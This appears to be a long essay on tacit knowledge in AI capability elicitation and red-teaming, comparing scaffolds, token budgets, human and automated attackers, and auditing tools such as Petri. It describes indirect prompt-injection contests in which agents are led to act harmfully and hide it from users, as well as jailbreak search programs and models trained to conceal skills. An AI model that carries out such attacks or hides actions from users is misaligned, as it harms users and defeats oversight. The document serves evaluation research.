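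In *Against intellectualism*, Noë (2005) replied that Stanley and Williamson had given no reason to take their proposal seriously. According to Navarro, others have contested its method and its reading of Ryle. Philosophers have since put forward new theories on both sides. Responding to the complaint that something tacit can't really be knowledge, Collins said that philosophers create this puzzle by starting from a definition rooted in explicit knowledge. He would instead treat knowing how to do something as the basic case.

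In practice, the dispute affects whether a retired red-teamer counts as knowing how to attack a new model. Stanley and Williamson allow that a ski instructor may know how to perform a stunt she can't perform herself. By the same reasoning, the red-teamer might know how to attack the model and be able to teach others, yet do badly at it themselves. Someone who equates know-how with ability would have to say that the red-teamer no longer knows how.

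### When writing it down is worth the cost

Cowan, David and Foray (2000) argued in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* that most of what people call tacit knowledge is uncodified because codifying it would cost more than it returns. A group may also know its codebook so well that its members never consult it, and an outsider who sees no book will wrongly conclude that the knowledge is tacit.

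Suppose a good guide to attacking a particular model takes 40 hours to write and saves each tester two hours a month. With ten testers, it takes two months to save the time spent writing it. If the developer replaces the model after six weeks, the guide has saved only 30 hours, and the team would have done better not to write it. With a hundred testers, the guide saves 40 hours in about six days. On this view, rapid turnover shortens the time in which a guide is useful but doesn't make the knowledge harder to write down, and sharing the guide with more testers can make up for the shorter time.

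If the economic argument is right, testers will write down general strategies before particular tricks. Inie and colleagues did find that the tricks went out of date sooner. But a general strategy leaves more for the reader to work out, as in Ryle's example of the poor chess player. Testers therefore have the least incentive to write down the specific, up-to-date detail that a beginner could use immediately.

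Whether a method is worth writing down also depends on who does the work and who benefits. A company that publishes its methods has to write them up, while much of the benefit goes to competitors and some may go to attackers. It could be reasonable for the company to write a guide for its own staff but unreasonable to release it, even if publication would improve outside testing.

Putting a skill into software can be more useful than describing it in prose. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, a study of a difficult physics measurement, Collins (2001) noted that people can make a procedure routine by packaging it in "turnkey" form, so that users no longer need the original skill. A scaffold is a package of this sort, and an evaluator can run it thousands of times without knowing why it works. But scaffolds can go out of date too, as CORE-Agent did between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5.

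Johnson, Lorenz and Lundvall (2002), in *Why all this fuss about codified and tacit knowledge?*, replied that Cowan and colleagues had neglected the difference between skill and knowledge about the world. They added that people can rarely codify a whole body of knowledge without losing something. Collins, in a related complaint about writers on economics and management, argued that designs and specifications look self-explanatory to people who share the background needed to read them, but that people from a different background have trouble using them.

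Cowan and colleagues seem most convincing about knowledge like the warehouseman's, where everyone can see what a catalogue would contain and roughly what it would cost. They are less convincing about unrecognised knowledge, because people can't judge whether something is worth writing down if they don't know they are doing it. The theories also predict different results if somebody paid experts generously to write a guide to a model that was not going to change. The economic argument implies that newcomers with the guide should come close to the experts. Collins would expect them to get much better at finding failures, but to keep misjudging which failures matter until they had spent time with people who make such judgements regularly.

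## How much does a measured capability depend on who elicited it?

If elicitation takes skill, two teams testing the same model on the same tasks should sometimes get very different scores. Computer security has several examples, mostly from capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, in which a person or model must break into a system or decode a file to find a hidden string of text called the flag.

### Second teams, higher scores

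InterCode-CTF is a set of 100 such challenges at about high-school level. OpenAI's GPT-4 solved 40 of them in the original 2023 study. Researchers at Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, redesigned the scaffold and reached 95% (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024, *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*). They used GPT-4o for most of the work and a second model for planning. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025), also from Palisade, summarised the result as a rise from 40% to 92% in five weeks with GPT-4o alone.

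That summary compares different models on different sets of challenges. The 40% was GPT-4's score on all 100 challenges. The 92% was GPT-4o's score on 85, because the team had dropped 15 as unsolvable, most of them because they relied on internet resources that were no longer available. The team also ran GPT-4o in the original scaffold, where it solved 30% of the 85 in one attempt and 50% in ten. The 92% allowed five attempts at each challenge, so the comparable baseline is between 30% and 50%, which makes the rise between 42 and 62 percentage points. The summary's 52-point rise falls within that range. In the original scaffold, the older GPT-4 did better than GPT-4o, solving 47% in one attempt.

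The original scaffold showed the model only the last five steps of its work and 500 characters of each command's output. The team noticed in the logs that the model often found a flag but ran out of turns before submitting it, so they allowed more turns. They also installed programs that the model had tried to use. The biggest improvement came from having the model write down a thought before each command. When the team later removed the changes one at a time, the model solved only two to eight fewer challenges each time, down from 81, so no single change explains the final score.

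Some of the answers may have been in the models' training data. The agent occasionally submitted a flag that belonged to a different challenge, and when the team told it to submit flags without doing any work, it got nine right, though seven looked easy. GPT-4o had the same training when it scored 30%, so memory can't explain the whole rise, but the extra attempts gave it more chances to use what it remembered.

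CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark from Meta, includes tests of buffer overflows, bugs in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. An attacker can use them to change what the program does. Meta's testers gave each model the program's code and asked for an input that would exploit the bug, with no room in the answer for reasoning. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 5%. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, thought this was unrealistically hard, because human researchers form a guess, test it and try again. Their system, Project Naptime, gave the model a debugger, a code browser, Python and up to 16 steps. GPT-4 Turbo then scored 71% with one attempt and 100% with ten.

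On a second group of tests, in which the model has to crash a program, Naptime raised the best score from 24% to 76%. But Glazunov and Brand reviewed the results and found that many of the programs could be crashed in a much easier way that Meta had not intended. Without those crashes, GPT-4 Turbo's score fell from 76% to 55%. A second team can therefore overestimate a capability as well as underestimate it, and here only the team's own checking revealed the error.

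### Palisade's open competitions

Petrov and Volkov suggested that follow-up work may raise a score because people have learned more about the model, put in more effort, or got lucky. They wanted results that did not depend on one team's assumptions, so in March 2025 Palisade invited anyone with an AI agent to compete in two hacking contests alongside human teams.

The first, AI vs. Humans, offered 20 challenges over 48 hours and a prize pool of $7,500. Of 403 registered teams, 158 solved at least one challenge. Six of those 158 were AI teams, which ran seven agents in total because Palisade ran two. Cyber Apocalypse followed a week later, with 62 challenges and 8,129 registered human teams, of which 3,994 solved at least one challenge. Only two AI teams entered, with four agents between them.

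| Agent | AI vs. Humans (20 challenges) | Cyber Apocalypse (62 challenges) | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | 19 | 20 | About 500 hours |
| Palisade, Claude Code | 19 | 5 | Existing tool with a CTF prompt |
| FCT | 19 | Did not enter | – |
| Imperturbable | 19 | Did not enter | 17 hours |
| Cyagent | 18 | Did not enter | – |
| Project S1ngularity | 14 | Did not enter | – |
| Palisade, ReAct&Plan | 14 | 2 | The InterCode-CTF scaffold |
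| Palisade, Aider | Did not enter | 3 | – |

Palisade chose the first set of challenges so that its own ReAct&Plan scaffold would solve about half. The scaffold solved 14, and four other agents solved 19 each. Palisade had just spent weeks raising its score on another benchmark, but it still underestimated how well other teams' agents would do.

Four agents finished one challenge short of a perfect score, so the contest had almost no room to show a difference between them, and the result doesn't establish that CAI's team wasted 483 hours. CAI finished 13 places above Imperturbable because the organisers ranked tied teams by speed. The 17 hours also exclude a lot of other people's work, because Imperturbable's entrant started from Claude Code and EnIGMA, a published scaffold for CTF challenges. The entrant spent most of the time on prompts instructing the model not to guess flags, to inspect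 a task before choosing a strategy, and to use suitable tools.

In Cyber Apocalypse, CAI solved four times as many challenges as Palisade's best agent. The first event used only challenges that an agent could solve on its own computer, but about two-thirds of those in Cyber Apocalypse required interacting with an external machine, which Palisade had not designed its scaffolds to do. This doesn't fully explain the gap, because roughly 20 challenges needed no external machine and Palisade's best agent solved five. Those 20 may have been harder than the challenges in the first event. Imperturbable did not enter, so nobody learned whether its 17 hours would have been enough.

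Anthropic enters Claude in public contests partly to compare it with students, professionals and other AI teams.

### When extra effort gained little

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, got a much smaller gain in an experiment published in 2024, which used 195 tasks including programming, web research and estimation. The raw version of GPT-4 solved 5% of them in a basic scaffold. The version OpenAI released in June 2023, after further training (post-training) to follow instructions and use tools, solved 30% in the same scaffold.

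METR tried to raise the score with better prompts and more tools. It also trained a second model on 8,947 human ratings to choose the best of eight possible actions at every step. The score rose to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant. OpenAI's post-training had added about three times as much to the score.

The comparison has weaknesses in both directions. METR spent only a day or two on the raw model, so 5% may be too low and the estimate of OpenAI's contribution too high. METR also had limited access for training the model itself and left several obvious techniques untried. It tentatively concluded that a model is hard to improve dramatically once its developer has trained it well for this kind of work, but still expected substantial room for improvement.

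I think the starting points explain much of the difference between METR's result and Google's. METR's basic scaffold already let the model run commands and see the results, while in Meta's test the model had to answer at once without reasoning. A second team gains most when the first has left out something essential, so a large elicitation gap may be better evidence that the first test was poor than that the second was excellent. More elaborate scaffolds don't reliably help. METR tried two open-source scaffolds with the same model, and both did noticeably worse than its basic one.

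A widely quoted estimate has the same limitation. The AI Security Institute (AISI) cites research indicating that elicitation can improve a model as much as increasing its training compute five to twenty times would. The range matches the findings of *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), which reviewed published techniques and estimated a "compute-equivalent gain" for each. This gain is C′/C, where C is the compute used to train the model and C′ is the compute that would have produced the same improved performance without the technique.

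One group trained a small model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic, although GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute. Davidson and colleagues therefore estimated that the gain on those tests was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20 times. Most of the techniques had gains above five times and some above 20, but the results varied greatly with the task. One technique was equivalent to more than 3,900 times the compute for following instructions but gave no gain on many other language tests.

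Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and did not have high confidence in any single estimate. Many of the techniques also involve further training, which an outside evaluator may not be able to do. Most importantly, each estimate compares using a technique with not using it. Two competent evaluators would both give a model a calculator, for example, so their scores could differ by far less than the estimate.

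### Budget, tools and judgement

People use "better elicitation" for changes that demand very different amounts of skill. An evaluator can pay for the model to work longer or make more attempts. They can also give it better tools, or use judgement, for instance by noticing in a transcript that the model has misunderstood the task.

Budget alone can have a large effect on measured capability. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published by AISI in March 2026, describes tests that AISI and the security company Irregular ran with much larger budgets than usual. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt, and about 8% of its tasks needed more than 10 million to solve. An attempt at the full limit cost around $10 on average.

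Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so the rate with T tokens was roughly a + b log₂T, where b is the gain from one doubling. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a gain of about 5.4 points for each of about 4.6 doublings. If the pattern continued, the next 5.4 points would require another 50 million tokens, and the 5.4 after that another 100 million.

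AISI's follow-up, *More compute, more capability*, converts such scores into time horizons. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. One recent model's horizon on hacking tasks rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about four hours with 50 million. For models from the previous year, the estimated trend in progress was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. The choice of token budget can therefore change both how capable a model looks and how fast the field seems to be moving.

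The effect of extra inference compute varies a lot between subjects. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, AISI researchers McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised budgets well above the usual published levels. Scores rose by about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, but by only 0.3 points on a benchmark of medical conversations and on one of two software benchmarks. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) describes a similar contrast within security. Extra budget helped models attack systems but brought no meaningful improvement on a test of investigating attacks, where models often used it for more searches after missing the crucial clue.

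Raising a limit takes no skill, but an evaluator has to know that it is worth doing. In 2024, METR's agents stopped improving by the time they had used 500,000 tokens, and AISI found that extra budget rarely changed results until late 2025. An evaluator who had learned from experience not to waste money on long runs would have had the wrong habit by 2026.

The evaluator also has to judge how a model may use its budget. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit repeated answers to the same question. On Humanity's Last Exam, this added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct and nine when it was not. A hacker usually finds out whether an attack worked, but someone asking an obscure factual question may not find out whether the answer is right. The evaluator has to decide which situation the test should resemble.

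Glazunov and Brand's results let us divide one rise in score among budget, tools and judgement. They tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller models, on the buffer-overflow tasks. Meta's prompt hadn't mentioned that the task involved exploiting a bug, so they left this out of theirs too. After reading the transcripts, they thought the omission was holding the smaller models back, so they tried adding a sentence telling the model to find and exploit a vulnerability.

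| Gemini 1.5 Flash | One attempt | Twenty attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompt | 0% | 1% |
| Naptime's tools | 1% | 26% |
| Naptime's tools and the extra sentence | – | 72% |

The total rise is 72 points. With Meta's prompt, going from one attempt to twenty adds one point, and then adding the tools brings 25 more. In the opposite order, the tools add one point and the extra attempts add 25. Neither order is more correct, because the tools and the extra attempts did little unless combined. Averaging the two orders gives each of them 13 points. The remaining 46 points came from the sentence, which cost nothing and which Glazunov and Brand thought of because they had read the transcripts.

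Even this division is rough. An attempt in Naptime could have up to 16 steps, so the row for tools includes some extra budget. The sentence might also have added much less without the tools. If the test was supposed to measure whether a model notices for itself that a program has a weakness, an evaluator might reasonably call the sentence a hint.

The breakdown is different for GPT-4 Turbo. Allowing ten attempts raised its score from 2% to 12%, adding only the tools raised it to 71%, and doing both raised it to 100%. The tools account for 69 of the 98 points gained if they are added first, and 88 if they are added second. The extra sentence that added 46 points on a weaker model could not have raised GPT-4 Turbo's score, which was already 100% without it.

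### Whether newer models need less elicitation

An evaluator's skill might matter less with stronger models, which may work out for themselves what weaker models had to be told. In *GPT-5 at CTFs*, Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) entered GPT-5 in an elite capture-the-flag contest using either OpenAI's Codex, a ready-made programming tool, or ChatGPT with a short prompt that told it to analyse the task and write a full solution. GPT-5 finished 25th of 368 active teams. They did not try a more elaborate scaffold, and GPT-5 might have done better with one. They also showed ChatGPT the error message when its solution failed, a step a scaffold would otherwise have had to perform.

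Programming benchmarks provide more direct comparisons. *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a 2026 survey, collected scores on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored from 33.6% to 53.6% in different scaffolds, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored from 73.2% to 77.6%. The Opus range covers fewer scaffolds, which could make it look narrower. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* likewise found differences of no more than eight points between scaffolds running the same model, although one scaffold could use up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another.

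How much a better scaffold raises the same model's score depends on the tasks and on the scaffold it replaces. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared those two specialised tools with METR's own general scaffolds and found no statistically significant difference for either Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5. METR's alternative to Claude Code was a simple loop that it already used regularly. On CORE-Bench, however, switching from the team's CORE-Agent scaffold to Claude Code had raised Opus 4.5's score from 42% to 78%.

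Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models with three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of office-assistant tasks such as searching the web and reading files. The results did not support Starace's prediction, made before collecting any data, that the most capable models would depend least on the scaffold. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy varied by 28 percentage points between scaffolds, while GPT-5.5's varied by only six.

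The figure of 28 leaves out runs affected by a software fault. If those runs are counted as failures, the difference is 14. Opus did worst in the simplest scaffold, but that scaffold also had different web tools from the other two, so scaffold design may not be the only cause. Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off. A model that can't reason at length before acting may benefit more from a scaffold that makes it plan.

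The choice of scaffold can also affect how well a model follows rules. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) describes tests of how well models obeyed a bank's conduct rules in five scaffolds. The choice of scaffold made a significant difference to one DeepSeek model and none to its successor. But overall, the evidence that the scaffold's effect varied between models was only suggestive, and the study did not measure capability.

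Newer models seem to need more budget. McFadyen and colleagues found that later models usually reached higher scores at large budgets because they solved harder tasks and did so more reliably. AISI's results on hacking tasks are consistent with this. An evaluator in 2026 may therefore underestimate a model's capability less by using an ordinary scaffold for a programming test than by stopping the model too early.

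### What academic papers report

Readers can't allow for any of this unless evaluators describe what they did. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, found 18,574 papers that had evaluated language models between January 2022 and April 2026. They compared the models in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of testing, using Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The median paper's models were 10.45 points behind. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 7.9 points behind Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about four points a year.

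Gringras and Salahshoor call this a "publication elicitation gap", but the number measures how old or cheap the models were, not the quality of the prompts or scaffolds. The gap also depends on when the testing happened, which only 18.4% of the full papers stated. In the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points.

The audit's findings on settings bear more directly on elicitation. Many recent models can reason at length before answering, and users can often turn this on or off. Researchers disclosed which setting they had used in only 21.2% of full papers on such models and 2.2% of abstracts. About half of the abstracts included conclusions about "AI" in general. A doctor who reads that AI fails at diagnosis may be unable to tell that the researchers tested a small model with its reasoning turned off. Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat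 the tests, so they can't say how many of the conclusions would change.

Disclosing the settings would still not reveal how hard the evaluators had tried. Starace points out that METR spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time tuning scaffolds for two models in one of its main papers on time horizons, and did less for the others. METR disclosed this and treats its figures as reasonable lower bounds. If a paper lists only the final scaffold, readers cannot tell whether a model got three weeks of attention or an afternoon.

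### Finding a scaffold and copying one

Much of what raised these scores is now in writing, so large elicitation gaps don't necessarily show that good evaluators know things they can't write down. Turtayev and colleagues published their code, and Glazunov and Brand turned their experience of finding bugs into five principles, such as giving the model room to reason and letting it make several independent attempts. The hard part was discovering what worked, and others could then copy it without repeating that work. Imperturbable's entrant borrowed two existing scaffolds and solved as many challenges as a team that had spent about 500 hours on its own scaffold. Palisade got the same score by giving Claude Code a prompt.

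Copying a setup that worked before has limits, as Palisade found in Cyber Apocalypse. Its Claude Code agent had solved 19 of 20 challenges a week earlier, but it failed at the new event, which required connections to other machines. Palisade could then explain most of the problem in a footnote. This resembles Collins's relational tacit knowledge, because anyone could have written "make sure the agent can reach external machines" beforehand if they had realised it mattered.

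*ReCreate* (2026) gives another reason copying the best scaffold may not be enough. Five leading scaffolds, all running GPT-4o, together solved 184 of 300 software problems, but the best one solved only 147. An evaluator who copied it would have missed 37 problems that the model solved with other scaffolds. Some of those extra solutions may have been due to luck, since five runs of a single scaffold would also solve more problems than one run.

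Software can also discover some elicitation methods. *Harness Engineering* (2026) describes a system that started with only a command line and revised its own scaffold using feedback from its runs. It reached 71.9% on a version of SWE-bench, and the scaffold it produced also worked with models from four families. The gains came from new tools, memory and other software, while changes to the main prompt slightly lowered the score. This suggests the parts of a scaffold that are easiest to copy exactly may also be the most useful with other models. However, a deliberately minimal scaffold reportedly reached about 74% on the same benchmark, so the search may not have found much that a good model needed. The search also relied on automatic scoring of each attempt, which is much harder to arrange for a test of whether a model gives dangerous advice.

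All of these experiments compare scaffolds, budgets and models more than they compare people. Measuring the evaluator's contribution would require giving several evaluators the same model, budget and starting tools. Ideally, the organisers would already know the model's true ability, for example because it had been trained to hide a particular skill. The evaluators could then exchange scaffolds, prompts and notes, and test a second model. If their scores converged, most of the original difference would have come from discoveries they could share in writing. If the same people still scored higher after everyone had read each other's notes, that would be much better evidence of a skill that is hard to write down.

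## Do experienced red-teamers find failures that novices and automated tools miss?

Public red-teaming contests are fairly close to an experiment on testers, because hundreds of people attack the same models under the same rules. In the contests that reported results by person, a small minority produced most of the successful attacks. It is harder to tell whether they were more skilled or just tried more often.

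### How success is spread among people

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic paid 324 American crowdworkers to hold short conversations with a model and try to make it behave badly. The workers made 38,961 attacks, and about 50 of them made roughly 80% of the total. Anthropic paid most of the workers by the task, and some inflated their counts by repeatedly using one template with different words filled in.

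Ganguli and colleagues also estimated how effective each worker was, using a separate model to score the most harmful reply in each conversation. They assigned workers to models at random, so nobody could do well by picking easy models. Some workers were particularly effective, which is reasonable evidence of a difference in skill, although workers chose their own topics and some topics were easier than others.

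Later contests had harder targets and cash prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers a month-long contest in which almost 2,000 people attacked AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers a three-week contest in which an attack usually counted only if the agent did something harmful and hid it from the user. For *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025), Mulla, Dawson and colleagues analysed 400 days of records from Crucible, a practice site run by the security company Dreadnode.

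| Source | People | Attempts | Success rate per attempt | Most active people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ganguli and colleagues | 324 | 38,961 | About 35%, by the workers' own rating | About 50 made 80% of attempts |
| Mulla and colleagues | 1,674 | 214,271 | 2.0% | One made 18% of attempts |
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | Almost 2,000 | About 1.8 million | 3.4% | – |
| Dziemian and colleagues | 464 | 271,588 | 3.2% | 50 made 88% of attempts |

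In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran, the 50 people with the most successes had about 88% of all successes, and the 50 with the most attempts made a similar share of all attempts. If these were the same 50 people, they succeeded about as often per attempt as everyone else and had more successes because they made more attempts. If the two groups only partly overlapped, the people with the most successes needed fewer attempts per success, which would be a sign of skill. Dziemian and colleagues think that a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence, but effort could explain the totals equally well.

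How widely an attack works is better evidence of skill. The researchers found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked across several scenarios and models. One person wrote every attack in the largest group, which worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Three other people each wrote all of another group. However, the researchers grouped attacks by similar wording, so the attacks of anyone who repeatedly reused their own text would tend to form a group. Other people may have had the same ideas but phrased them differently.

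Counting successes also treats easy and hard ones alike. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most robust model in the contest, and only 0.5% of attempts on it succeeded. The researchers reran 44 of the attacks that had beaten it, and these worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Almost none of the attacks that had beaten one of the weakest models worked on Opus 4.5. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports a similar spread in difficulty in a ten-day contest with 217 active players, where about 98% solved the introductory task and about 34% solved the last one. A test made up of easy failures would show almost no difference between a novice and an expert.

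None of these figures are broken down by experience. The closest to a direct comparison comes from Ganguli and colleagues, who also attacked the models informally themselves and found a successful type of attack that was missing from the crowd's 38,961 attacks. But they had built the models, so they had inside knowledge as well as practice. They also noticed that none of the workers had tried to get harmful code out of the models, which were trained partly on code. The instructions hadn't mentioned this, and one more sentence might have been enough to get workers to try it.

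### People against software

On Crucible, people who automated any of their attempts at a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for people who worked entirely by hand. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones eight. In one case a program failed 613 times before it succeeded, and Mulla and colleagues think a person would have given up after dozens of failures. When people succeeded by hand, they were quicker, taking a median of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6 for automated successes.

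The comparison is hard to interpret because users chose whether to automate. Those who could write the software were probably more experienced already, and anyone who solved a challenge in two minutes had no reason to write any. In 187 of the 347 cases counted as automated, the user had also worked by hand. The higher success rate in automated cases therefore partly reflects the users' skill.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) made a fairer comparison in *The Attacker Moves Second*, using 29 scenarios in which human contestants and a search program attacked the same defended models. The program used a language model to propose variations on earlier attempts and kept the promising ones. It succeeded in 69% of the scenarios, with up to 800 queries per scenario. In every scenario, at least one contestant succeeded.

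That perfect record combines the efforts of a large crowd. If 300 people each have a 1% chance of breaking a scenario, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A crowd with no experts can therefore beat a program. The program also had only one run at each scenario, and its results varied a lot from run to run.

Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, beating the program by about two scenarios, and the other two did worse than the program. The three had not put the same effort into every scenario. This is weak evidence that the best human testers were ahead of software in 2025, and fairly good evidence that an ordinary keen contestant was not.

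By July 2026, OpenAI had trained a model, GPT-Red, specifically to attack other models. It learned by self-play, in which an attacker and a defender practise against each other. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports a test on environments from the contest run by Dziemian and colleagues. GPT-Red wrote new attacks to replace the human ones, and its average success rate was substantially higher. The researchers added that this did not make it better than human red-teamers in general. People had already built the environments and decided what would count as a success, so GPT-Red only had to find attacks that worked.

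In another test, GPT-Red attacked a programming agent in ten scenarios it had not trained on. It could choose which scenario to attack next and use what it learned in one scenario in others, so it was deciding where to look on a small scale. One attack GPT-Red learned closely resembles the type that had worked most often for the human contestants. It may have found this attack through practice, or the model it was built from may have been trained on text describing it.

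People and software also miss different things. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) notes that human testers often miss effective inputs that look unnatural, which algorithms with access to a model's internals can find. Nasr and colleagues looked through their program's attacks and noticed no strategy that wasn't already in the literature or on the internet.

Costs are difficult to compare. Dziemian and colleagues had a $40,000 prize pool, or about $4.60 per successful attack, and the larger contest of 2025 paid less than $3. These sums leave out the cost of running the models and the time of contestants who won nothing. For automated tools, researchers mostly publish numbers of queries rather than dollar costs. Nasr and colleagues used a search program that usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

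### Automated auditors in late 2026

Companies also use models to look for bad behaviour more broadly, including deception and flattery. Anthropic released a well-known tool for this, Petri, in October 2025. It argued that models now have far more possible behaviours than researchers could test by hand.

A Petri audit begins with a seed, a written instruction describing the kind of audit to run. An auditor model invents a scenario to fit the seed and talks to the target model over many turns. If an approach fails, the auditor can roll the conversation back and try something else, as the early red-teamer did to get rid of the werewolves. A judge model then scores the transcript. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios in January, and *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) reports that this version came with 181 seeds.

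Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, according to *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026). Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, took over Petri's development in May 2026.

The main weakness of these audits is a lack of realism. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) explains that an auditor has to make up a whole environment, which can be contrived or inconsistent and may reveal to the target that it is being tested. The study starts its audits from real programming sessions instead. Anthropic has added a component to Petri that runs the target inside the scaffold it would have in real use.

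A weak auditor can also miss most of what a better one would find. *ANCHOR* (2026) compares Petri with a newer tool, also called ANCHOR, on Claude Haiku 4.5. The model's harm and risk score was 13.0 when audited with Petri and 82.1 when audited with ANCHOR. ANCHOR has a specially trained auditor and lets the target take real actions in a live environment, while Petri's auditor simulates the results of the target's actions. The researchers then gave Petri ANCHOR's tasks and a stronger auditor model, but the highest score was still only 12.9.

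ANCHOR's developers ran this comparison, and another team might have found more failures with Petri. Even so, a company using only Petri would have had a reassuring score for a model that another tool could lead into serious harm. Replacing human testers with software doesn't remove the elicitation gap, because somebody still has to choose and set up the software.

### How software picks up a skill nobody has described

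A program can copy a judgement that the person making it can't explain. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), describe a simple case from 1970. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality test results whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician he fitted a formula of the form

judgement = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₁₁x₁₁,

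where the x's are a patient's scores on the test's 11 scales and the b's are the weights that best reproduced that clinician's own judgements. The clinicians never had to say what weights they used. On new patients, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because a formula treats the same scores the same way every time and a person does not.

A model can similarly learn from a collection of successful attacks without anyone writing down why they worked. It can also learn without human examples, by trying many attacks and keeping those that succeed. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) reports that some automated methods keep prompts or an archive of varied attacks for later use, some keep a trained attacker, and others keep a program that produces attacks. A beginner could study an archive or a program, but a trained attacker consists of numbers that even experts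 can't read, though anyone can copy them.

Models may also be able to put an expert's skill into words. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) tested how well GPT-4o responded to students' mistakes when given different kinds of guidance. Compared with no guidance, a framework that earlier researchers had developed from interviews with expert tutors raised the average score by 0.47. Guidance that a model wrote after reading conversations by expert and novice tutors raised it by 0.72, and guidance that the model wrote without any examples raised it by 0.43. Much of the benefit therefore came from what the model already knew. Nobody seems to have tried this with red-teamers' transcripts, but it would be fairly cheap to do.

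Interviewing experts patiently can achieve something similar. Kahneman and Klein describe how nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could spot life-threatening infections before blood tests did, but at first could not say how. Researchers asked them about specific incidents and compiled a list of signs, some of which were not in the medical literature. They then turned the list into a training programme for new nurses.

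All this weakens the claim that tacit skill limits codification. If software counts as codification, people can codify a skill that no one has put into words, given enough examples or a dependable way to score attempts. The limit then applies to tasks without a dependable score. Kahneman and Klein likewise thought that an algorithm should replace human judgement only if there is a reliable measure of success, a body of similar cases, and little chance that changing conditions will make the algorithm obsolete.

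Red-teaming meets the first of these requirements only in part. A program can check whether an agent sent a file to the wrong address, but people can often dispute whether a reply is harmful. Ganguli and colleagues asked reviewers to rate the success of 1,000 of the crowd's attacks and measured their agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.32 on a five-point scale and 0.55 with yes-or-no ratings that excluded the attackers' own. Software trained on such ratings would reproduce a good deal of the disagreement.

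People also still choose most of the targets. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), the audits looked only for known failures, each with its own seed and a scoring guide from 1 to 10. The guide for attempts to get past a model's refusals, for example, has separate bands for a clear refusal, a refusal that leaks some help, partial help and full help. The auditor model invented only the scenario. Feffer and colleagues found that instructions for human red-teamers tend to concern a particular field, such as healthcare, while instructions for AI agents tend to target harm in general. One of the Chinese practitioners Ren and colleagues interviewed thought automated tools needed experts to get them started in any field without existing data.

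This division of work may not last. Models already invent scenarios and grade the results, and they could also propose new kinds of failure to look for. But a company would still need someone to decide which failures were serious enough to delay a release.

### When a tester's intuition deserves trust

Kahneman and Klein agreed on when to trust expert intuition, though they had expected to disagree. Kahneman had spent his career showing that such intuition is often wrong, and Klein had spent his studying firefighters and others whose intuition is often right. They adopted the economist Herbert Simon's view that skilled intuition is recognition, in which something in a situation calls up a pattern the expert has met before. People can learn such patterns only if the patterns exist, and only through long practice with quick, clear feedback. A fire commander's sense that a building is about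 to collapse can meet these conditions, but a trader's sense that a share price will rise does not, because public information contains almost no patterns to recognise.

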